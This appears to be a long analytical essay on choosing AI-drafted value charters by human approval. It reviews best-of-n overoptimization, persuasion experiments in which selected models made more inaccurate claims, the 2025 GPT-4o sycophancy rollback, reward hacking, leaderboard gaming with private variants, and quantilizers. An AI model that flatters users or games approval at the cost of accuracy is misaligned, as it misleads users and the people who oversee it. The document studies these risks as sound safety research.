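Nobody in this exchange denies that training on approval can reward misleading output, and the dispute suggests when this is likely. When most of each story was missing, the model could not give better answers, so it could earn a higher reward only by making more appealing arguments. In the additive model, this is the case where quality barely varies and appeal makes up nearly all of the winner's lead. Once the model could read the story and the reward model could compare the answer with it, answering correctly became a good way to earn a high reward.

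### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n, scoring candidate replies by how persuasive they were predicted to be. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 0-to-100 scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

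To make the models more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. It was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Conversations averaged seven turns, so a typical participant received about seven replies selected this way.

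With two open Llama models, this selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The drop in accuracy was probably a by-product of selection. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and selection added 1.15 of these on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the quantity of information, and a model that includes more of it seems to get more of it wrong.

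However, the number of claims can't explain the whole gain. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add only about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have picked up other persuasive features of the replies, which the experiments don't identify. A developer who selects charters with a reward model could easily have a score that works without clearly understanding why.

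Imitating successful conversations had different effects from choosing among candidates. Training the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't measurably change persuasion.

Selection also helped the leading commercial models of early 2025 much less, raising their persuasive effect by an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are so consistent that selecting among them with the reward model makes little difference. This fits the additive model, in which the winner's lead is proportional to the standard deviation of approval. The researchers also point out that all the candidates at each turn came from the same prompt. Candidates from several prompts would have varied more, so the study's figures probably understate what selection can do.

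Instructions and developer training made a bigger difference than selection did with these models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The same version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. A developer who compares only a few charters may therefore still choose a very appealing one, because the proposer's training and instructions have already made every draft appealing.

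*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive newer models are without any selection among replies. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. Although the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, a model's effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional fundraisers.

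The models' advantage again seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

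Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones were. If ratifiers are no better at noticing errors, a proposer will lose little approval for confidently stating false things.

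When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a charter should be judged by what its ratifiers would think of it after a year, a vote taken right after reading may greatly overstate its quality. But the fading alone doesn't show that the original persuasion was misleading, because people forget good arguments too.

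### A product update that users approved of

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

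OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how users' approval influenced the update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before the release, it ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it.

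Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no specific test for it in its release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results and positive reactions from users. It released the update and now says this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured whether users liked the replies. A flattering reply that earns a thumbs-up in training is likely to please users in an A/B test too. Asking new ratifiers to score a winning charter has the same weakness.

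How much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings is less clear. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and published no figures for the size of the effect or the contribution of each change. The episode is good evidence that approval can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about what caused it.

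User feedback also helped to reveal the model's sycophancy. OpenAI monitored early use, including what users were saying about the model, and the problem was clear within two days of the release. Perhaps people who enjoyed individual replies began to object once they had seen more of them. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

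### Selecting for persuasion on both sides

In the experiments described so far, each audience heard from only one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that selecting for persuasiveness can improve people's judgement if an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side.

The experiment used difficult questions from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. Each question was about a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The judges could not read the story, but the models advising them could. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the alternative format, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Both formats had the same total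 word limit. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive with best-of-16 sampling. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used a preference model, which acts as a reward model, to select the one most likely to convince the judge.

| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
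| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers became more persuasive.

Some arithmetic shows why a single adviser can do harm. The judge is correct when an adviser with the right answer wins and when an adviser with the wrong answer loses. Each kind of adviser appears half the time, so:

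accuracy = ½ + ½ × (win rate of right advisers − win rate of wrong advisers)

If both right and wrong advisers always persuaded the judge, the judge would do no better than guessing. The language-model judges were correct 54 per cent of the time, so right advisers won only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 56 points for human judges. Best-of-16 helps both kinds of adviser, but in these tests it helped the wrong ones more.

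Selection makes both sides of a debate more appealing, so much of its effect cancels out. The correct side has a further advantage because the story supports it. Khan and colleagues measured this advantage in a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters. All the models did better when they defended the correct answer, and the most persuasive ones gained the most.

People also did much better with a single adviser than with no help, even though the adviser was wrong half the time and best-of-16 selection had made it more persuasive. The decline in accuracy with more persuasive advisers was measured with a language model as the judge, so it may not be as large for people.

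Debate does not always help. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022), *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Debate may work only when the format gives judges enough information to assess the arguments. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, each question had one correct answer, the story contained the evidence for it, and judges knew which quotations they could trust.

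### Applying the results to charters

In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the reward rose during training in both the original set-up and the repaired one. The model was no more accurate after training in the original set-up, but its accuracy rose by 23 points in the repaired one. The researchers could tell these outcomes apart only because they knew the correct answers. Charters have no correct answers to check against, so people who choose among them see only the approval scores, which would rise in either case.

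The error rates that Wen and colleagues found probably don't apply to charters. Unlike a model that must answer questions about a story it can't read, a proposer that writes charters has plenty of moral and political argument to draw on, so its drafts can differ in real quality. But the ratifiers are in much the same position as the evaluators, or a worse one. They have a few minutes per charter and no passage to check it against, so they could well approve a fluent charter with a serious flaw.

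The persuasion experiments are closer to the choice of a charter, because they too dealt with opinions on contested questions. They probably exaggerate the danger in some respects, since their models were told to persuade and the proposer is not. Ratifiers also read a fixed text instead of talking with a model, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A one-page limit on charters would also restrict the number of claims, which was the main source of the models' advantage. It wouldn't prevent appealing phrases or convenient omissions, and attaching a long explanatory note to each charter would undo much of the benefit.

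Researchers could partly measure the quality of charters by checking their factual claims. A charter about future people, for example, may depend on a claim about how well anyone can predict harms three centuries ahead. Researchers could compare the accuracy of such claims in winning charters and in random drafts from the same pool. If the winners were less accurate, selection would be harming at least one part of quality. If they were equally accurate, researchers would learn little about the other parts, because most of what makes a charter good or bad is not a matter of fact.

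OpenAI's experience resembles the choice of a charter in a different way, since the company relied on what users liked to decide how its model should behave. But OpenAI had two advantages that people ratifying a charter lack. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could judge the update a mistake by a written standard. People choosing that standard have no higher document to consult. OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users, whose experience revealed the problem within days, while a charter that neglects people in the distant future could stay in force for decades without anyone noticing the harm.

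The debate result is the most hopeful of these, but also the hardest to apply. Ratifiers could read each leading charter together with the strongest case against it, using best-of-n to select both the charters and the objections. An opponent could point out a false claim, a group whose interests the charter ignores, or a case in which its rules lead to something the ratifiers would reject. The ratifiers could check such objections by reading the charter and working through the case, much as the judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues could rely on genuine quotations. But for questions such as whether a harm in three hundred years should count as much as one today, nobody has shown that the better position is easier to defend, and a debate might favour the side with the more appealing arguments.

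## How many drafts to compare, and how to count them

The simplest way to limit selection pressure is to compare fewer drafts. Best-of-n selection can multiply the chance that a rare, dangerously seductive charter wins by up to n, so cutting the pool from 100 charters to 10 reduces the worst-case chance by a factor of ten. In the normal model, it also lowers the winner's expected quality from 8.7 points to 5.3.

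Whether a larger pool is worth its risk depends on the point at which more drafts stop helping. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, because they can score thousands of texts more cheaply than people can.

### Where more drafts stop helping

Gao and colleagues measured the turning point in 2022. Buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then used a language model to generate up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, selected the answer the proxy scored highest, and checked how the gold model scored it.

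The gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n. The coefficient α describes how quickly selection raises the gold score at first, and β describes how quickly the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000.

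The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 drafts.

That number is very sensitive to β. The next table keeps α at 1 and gives the gains in standard deviations of the gold score:

| β | Best number of drafts | Gain at that number | Gain with 10 drafts | Gain with 147 drafts |
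|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | about 24 million | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.50 |

A developer who assumes that β is 0.25 and compares 147 drafts loses the entire gain if β is actually 0.5. With 10 drafts, the developer keeps nearly all of the possible gain in the first row, most of it in the second and half of it in the third. When β is unknown, a small pool is safer and often loses little of the possible gain.

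Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they tolerated harder selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Today's reward models start from much stronger language models and may need less data. Even so, a developer who trains one on a few hundred comparisons of charters should check that it predicts preferences better than chance before using it to screen drafts.

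Using a better model to write the drafts doesn't make a large pool safer. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, the answers were better from the start and gained less from selection. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed.

### Finding the turning point

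In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine when such a turning point must exist and how to find it. They call overoptimization "reward hacking", and "inference-time" means that the selection is among finished outputs and doesn't change the model.

Their main theorem has two conditions. First, selecting harder must shift probability steadily from lower-scoring drafts to higher-scoring ones. (The technical term is strict total positivity of order 2.) Second, the rate at which a draft's log-probability changes as selection gets harder must be continuous and must increase with the draft's score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The theorem then states that, as selection gets harder, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possibilities:

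- Quality keeps rising, as it does in the normal model when quality and appeal are independent.
- Quality rises and then falls, as in the example of charters that become too reassuring.
- Quality falls from the start, as it does when appeal varies more than quality and there is a strong trade-off between them.
- Quality falls and then rises, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking.

However, the theorem is too broad. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the earlier example of a disarming passage in one charter out of 100 is a counterexample. In that example, the winner's expected quality rises, falls and rises again as the pool grows. (Quality has no strict bounds in the example, but trimming its rarest extremes would not change the pattern.) For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if average quality, plotted against approval rank, rises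 to a single peak and then falls. Otherwise, a developer who finds one turning point can't assume that there are no more.

Khalaf and colleagues call the point where quality starts to fall, although the score keeps rising, the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is the n that satisfies:

∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

As before, u is a draft's level in the approval ranking, and q(u) is the average quality of drafts at that level. The expression in brackets is positive when u is above e^(−1/n) and negative when below. For n = 100 the boundary is 0.99, so a slightly larger pool makes drafts in the top 1 per cent more likely to win and all other drafts less likely. At the threshold, the quality gained from the first group equals the quality lost from the second.

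In the reassurance example, the threshold is a little over 30 drafts.

The algorithm HedgeTune estimates the threshold from a sample of drafts that have both a score and a measured true reward. It converts the scores to levels, uses the true rewards in place of q(u), and searches numerically for the n at which the sum is zero. A developer can run it without access to the model that wrote the drafts, and has to calibrate only once for each combination of proposer and scoring method.

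The same method can tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n still generates n drafts but picks the winner by a weighted lottery. Each draft's chance is proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives every draft an equal chance and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If three charters score 80, 75 and 70 and λ is 0.2 per point, their chances are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Raising λ helps as long as higher-scoring drafts are still better on average, when each draft is weighted by its chance of winning the lottery. The best λ is the value at which the weighted covariance between score and quality first reaches zero.

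Best-of-Poisson takes the top-scoring draft from a pool of random size. The system sets the size by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adding one, so that there is always at least one draft. The method's theoretical appeal is that it closely approximates the distribution that reaches a given average score with the least possible KL divergence, which a language model can't sample from directly. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that it comes within 0.007 nats of that distribution when scores are uniformly distributed. For 200 people choosing a charter, such a small reduction in divergence hardly matters, and the multiplier is μ + 1, the average number of drafts.

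In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and made the score misleading only among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward then rose and fell as they expected. Even when the score was misleading for only the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 drafts.

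A second test used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. An established reward model served as the true reward. Wherever overoptimization appeared, tuning n or λ found the point where the true reward peaked. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means choosing a draft at random.

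### What could calibrate a choice of values

HedgeTune works in these tests because the researchers can look up the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that in practice a language model acting as judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use, could supply it. That solution is doubtful for charters, because such a judge has probably learned from human approval too and may give high scores to the same moving first paragraphs that the ratifiers like.

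The slow panel suggested earlier would be better. Perhaps twenty people would work through hard cases for several months, and their verdicts would come fairly close to the standard, which is what ratifiers would think after a year. But the panel would be expensive, and its members may grow attached to a text after spending months with it.

People could also judge behaviour instead of wording. A model could answer a set of difficult questions under each charter, and people could rate the answers without seeing the charter. Like OpenAI's method of scoring changes to its Model Spec, this would reduce the effect of fine phrasing but not remove it.

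Researchers could also plant faults. They could copy reasonable charters, make one clause contradict another or remove a vulnerable group's protection, and see whether the faulty copies reach the top of the ranking. They would know for certain which copies were worse, but they would learn only about faults somebody had thought of.

A judge who shares even part of the ratifiers' weakness can set the threshold in the wrong place. In the reassurance example, suppose the calibrating panel notices only half of the penalty, so it measures quality at reassurance level x as x − x²/40 instead of x − x²/20. It would then set the threshold at about 20,000 drafts instead of a little over 30, and by that point most of the improvement from selection would be gone.

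Whether a pool of 100 is too large depends on how good the top 1 per cent of charters are, and a random sample of 60 will usually contain none of them. It would make more sense to have people or a reward model score 1,000 charters for approval, then send the slow panel mostly those with scores near the top.

### Drafts that nobody has judged

Gao and colleagues treated the number of comparisons behind a reward model as a side question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, make it central. They imagine a large universe of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A selection rule knows the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses and has a KL divergence of at most K. Its gain over a random response is then at most:

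σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The fraction p is the share of all responses that are relevant to the question. When all the charters answer the same question, p is 1.

The limit from K is the familiar one that a small divergence allows only a small gain. The limit from M depends on how many drafts people have judged, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. If the drafts' merits are independent, these comparisons provide no information about any other draft, so the best guess is that an unjudged draft is average. A rule that picks an unjudged draft therefore gains nothing on average, however many drafts the proposer wrote.

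The formula follows in a few steps. Let Z be the lead of the best judged draft over the average, or zero if no judged draft is above average. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × lead) over the judged drafts. Each term in that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), and there are at most 2pM relevant terms, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

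average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives the limit.

With 200 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling is about 3.5σ. It rises only to 4.1σ with 2,000 comparisons and is still 2.7σ with 20. A knockout tournament among 201 charters, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, takes 200 comparisons. If every verdict is correct, the winner is the best of the 201 and is about 2.7σ above the average, compared with the ceiling of 3.5σ.

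Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of drafts, n, should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Using fewer drafts than this wastes some of the judging, and using more means choosing among the extra drafts based on the scoring model's errors.

The experiments tested the relationship with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured which pool size, up to 8,192 responses, gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, that peak rose almost exactly with √(log M) (R² = 0.992), compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M itself. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, so the experiments show that returns diminish steeply but don't always determine the exact curve. The pattern held with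 noisy labels, when about a third of the verdicts differed from the noiseless ones.

The experiments also show that "unjudged drafts add nothing" is not literally true. The 128 test prompts were new to the proxies, so none of the responses to them had been part of a comparison, yet selection still raised the gold score. Reward models generalise from judged texts to similar ones, whereas the theorem assumes that each draft's merit is independent of every other's. Charters also resemble one another, so if people dislike ten that ignore the poor, a reward model can reasonably give an eleventh a lower score. But it can't learn how people would react to an argument that appears in none of the judged charters, and a very large pool is likely to contain such arguments.

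### What a perfect reward model would leave unsolved

None of these studies measures how well people's preferences track quality. The main experiments all take their preferences from a gold model, treat its scores as the truth, and measure the errors a smaller model makes when imitating it. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between people's labels and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

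For charters, the gold score corresponds to quality plus appeal. Suppose a reward model predicts that sum with independent error of variance 50. Its scores then have a variance of 25 + 25 + 50 = 100, and the highest-scoring of 100 charters scores, on average, 25.1 points above the mean. About 12.5 of those points are error, 6.3 are appeal and 6.3 are quality. A perfect reward model would remove the error and raise expected quality to 8.9 points, but appeal would rise to 8.9 as well.

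A turning point measured against a gold model is therefore poor evidence that the same number of drafts is safe for choosing values. If people's approval also stops tracking quality among the most approved charters, as in the reassurance example, quality will probably start to fall with fewer drafts than these experiments suggest. It seems wiser to stay well below the numbers they found.

### Drafts screened before the ratifiers see them

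A cap on n works only if n includes every draft that could have won. Suppose the rules allow ten charters, and the proposer writes 100 versions of each and submits the one that a reward model scores highest. The ratifiers see only ten drafts, but if the reward model predicts their approval well, the winner is nearly the same as the best of 1,000. The multiplier is then 1,000 instead of 10, so a seductive charter that the proposer writes once in 10,000 attempts could win up to 10 per cent of the time, while the limit calculated from the official count is 0.1 per cent.

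Simulated ratifiers cause this problem most directly, because their purpose is to discard drafts that people would reject. In the Habermas Machine, group members read four statements from a pool that may have held 64. This screening saves people a lot of reading, and a developer may well want it, but the count should still include the discarded drafts.

Approval-based training is harder to count. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, developers usually fit the reward model r to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard formula gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

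P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When the developer then trains the language model on r, a penalty on KL divergence keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. One of the survey's examples is a question about who is president of South Africa. The rejected answer was "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. It was more up to date, but also longer and more courteous. A reward model fitted to many such pairs can learn to reward length and courtesy as well as up-to-date information.

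In theory, training a proposer with a KL penalty can be counted in drafts. Ideally, such training produces a distribution that best-of-Poisson closely approximates, so it is almost as if each draft from the trained proposer were the best of a pool of drafts from the untrained one. If that pool held 50 drafts on average, choosing among ten charters from the trained proposer would apply about as much selection pressure as choosing among 500 from the untrained one.

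We shouldn't expect to measure the equivalent number precisely. Real training doesn't reach the ideal distribution, and the people who rated chat answers weren't judging charters, so their preferences may differ from the ratifiers'. Nor can we get the number from KL divergence, which is unreliable for comparing training with best-of-n. But a multiplier measured from the trained model clearly undercounts selection for approval, because that selection starts before there are any drafts to compare, as with the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update.

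A developer could avoid approval-based training by using an earlier version of the model as the proposer. Liu and colleagues point out that models without this training can produce unhelpful, misleading or unsafe text, so the drafts might be worse in other ways. An easier precaution is to have both versions write charters and give them to the same ratifiers and the same slow panel. If the ratifiers prefer the approval-trained model's charters but the panel doesn't, much of the difference in approval is probably due to the charters' appeal.

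Other filters matter less. If a check for factual errors removes half the charters, it can double the probability of any that remain, so it doubles the multiplier. But it favours appealing charters only if they also tend to be more accurate. A complete record should include such filters, but they are no reason to shrink the pool.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

People have already disputed how to count candidates on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. The company that runs it, long known as LMArena, also lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the community had evaluated more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release ones.

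In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 variants and then released only one model, which took second place. Visitors to the leaderboard saw one entry, when an accurate count would have been 27.

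Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They used Cohere's models to test how much private variants could help. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

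Their simulation is less convincing. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. A single simulation can't produce both. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, and the researchers had to assume a figure for that.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* criticises the simulation on this ground. The company calculates that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote. It also says that Cohere's identical models scored within each other's margins of error. The company denies favouring anyone, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle.

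*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked from the reply, explains the disagreement about numbers. Variants can differ in score because of luck in the votes or because users prefer some of them. Continued voting removes the differences due to luck. The note treats the remaining differences as harmless because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

The charter model supports LMArena on luck but not on the rest. Suppose a group privately tests 27 charters, each on a panel of 200, and publishes the winner. The winner's lead averages 14.4 points, of which 6.9 are quality, 6.9 are appeal and 0.6 are luck. Fresh votes remove the 0.6. The remainder is a real improvement only to the extent that popularity tracks quality, which more votes can't establish. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) offers the sceptical opinion, not a measured result, that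 preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's outputs are to typical users.

Singh and colleagues have some evidence for their view. They trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a rival on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena objects that a language model judged the comparisons instead of people. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that a model can become much better at winning comparisons on such prompts without gaining knowledge.

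The Llama 4 release is another example. LMArena said that the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

Unequal screening also distorts competition. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can test variants privately. The same could happen if several groups each submitted one charter. Suppose one group's charters average 10 points worse than a rival's. The weaker group tests 27 privately and submits the highest scorer, while the rival submits its first draft. On average, the weaker group's charter scores 4.4 points higher than the rival's but is 3.1 points worse in quality.

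Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a stated number of variants at a time, for example three. LMArena made the milder promise that, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants, sets no numerical limit and shares the results privately. Scores from before a release remain preliminary until enough new votes come in.

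LMArena had also defended itself by noting that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison replied that this misses the point, because a developer can still pick the highest-scoring of dozens of variants and leave the rest unpublished. With charters, publishing the losing scores would help ratifiers, who would otherwise have no reason to discount the score of a charter that had beaten 26 others.

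### Keeping an honest count

The pool should therefore include every draft that a person or model could have rejected for lack of approval, starting from the proposer's first output. The developer can fix the number of drafts in advance, log each one as the proposer writes it, and publish the whole log with any scores. If there are too many drafts for people to read, the developer can show them a random sample from the log. Random sampling adds no selection pressure because it doesn't depend on the drafts' scores.

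Independent auditors could check much of this by running the proposer with the same instructions and comparing their drafts with the submitted ones. If a reward model scored the submitted charters far higher on average, that would suggest unreported screening. In the normal model, the best of 100 drafts scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so auditors could detect heavy screening with a handful of charters. The better of two drafts scores about 0.6 above the average, so auditors would need more charters to detect that level of screening.

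The log can't capture versions of a clause that the proposer drops before it answers. Many current models reason at length first, and a proposer might reject several versions because it predicts that readers will dislike them. In doing so, it simulates the ratifier and screens out what the ratifier would reject. This requires no hidden aim, only training that rewards pleasing text. A cap of ten drafts doesn't limit this screening, because the cap applies only to finished drafts. Instructions can discourage it, for example by asking for the charter that the proposer can best defend and not mentioning a vote.

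## Drawing at random from the best-approved drafts

A cap on the number of drafts works only if the developer counts honestly, and a smaller pool contains fewer good drafts. A lottery among the best-approved drafts limits selection pressure to the same degree however many drafts compete. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this rule in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a way for an AI system to choose among actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the rule as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

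Applied to charters, a quantilizer works like this:

1. The proposer writes N charters.
2. The ratifiers score them, and the developer ranks them by mean score.
3. The developer keeps the top fraction q and discards the rest.
4. A random draw picks the winner, with the same chance for every charter that remains.

With 100 charters and q = 10 per cent, ten charters enter the draw and each has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. If q is 100 per cent, every charter enters and the scores have no effect. If q is so small that only one charter remains, the rule is the same as best-of-n.

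### The guarantee and its proof

Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the scores fail to reveal. Give each charter a number for the harm it would do, which can be zero but not negative. Let h be the average harm of charters as the proposer writes them, before any selection. Then:

expected harm of the charter drawn ≤ h/q

A pool of N charters contains Nh total harm on average. The qN charters in the draw can't contain more harm than the whole pool. Each has the same chance of winning, so the winner's expected harm is the total harm of those qN charters divided by qN, which on average is at most Nh/(qN) = h/q.

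The proof doesn't depend on how ratifiers score, so the guarantee holds even if every harmful charter ends up at the top of the ranking. If one charter in 1,000 is harmful and ratifiers always prefer harmful charters, a random draw from the top 100 in a pool of 1,000 selects a harmful charter 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-1,000 selects a harmful charter whenever the pool contains one, which happens 63 per cent of the time.

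Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee selects more strongly for approval. If a rule makes some charter more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and that charter is the only harmful one, the rule breaks the guarantee. A rule that keeps the guarantee no matter which charters are harmful must therefore hold every charter's multiplier at or below 1/q. Within that limit, a rule gets the most approval by giving the highest-scoring charters the full multiplier until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a draw from the top fraction q does.

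### Compared with taking the highest score

A fair comparison between the lottery and best-of-n needs a common measure of how strongly each selects for approval. One measure is the winner's average position in the approval ranking, scaled from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For best-of-10 this is 10/11, or about 0.91. For a random draw from the top fraction q it is 1 − q/2, so the two match when q is 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

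The next table compares these two rules with two others. The gains are in points above the average draft in the normal model, and the lotteries draw from a large pool.

| Rule | Multiplier | KL divergence | Gain in approval | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 nats | 11.1 | 5.3 |
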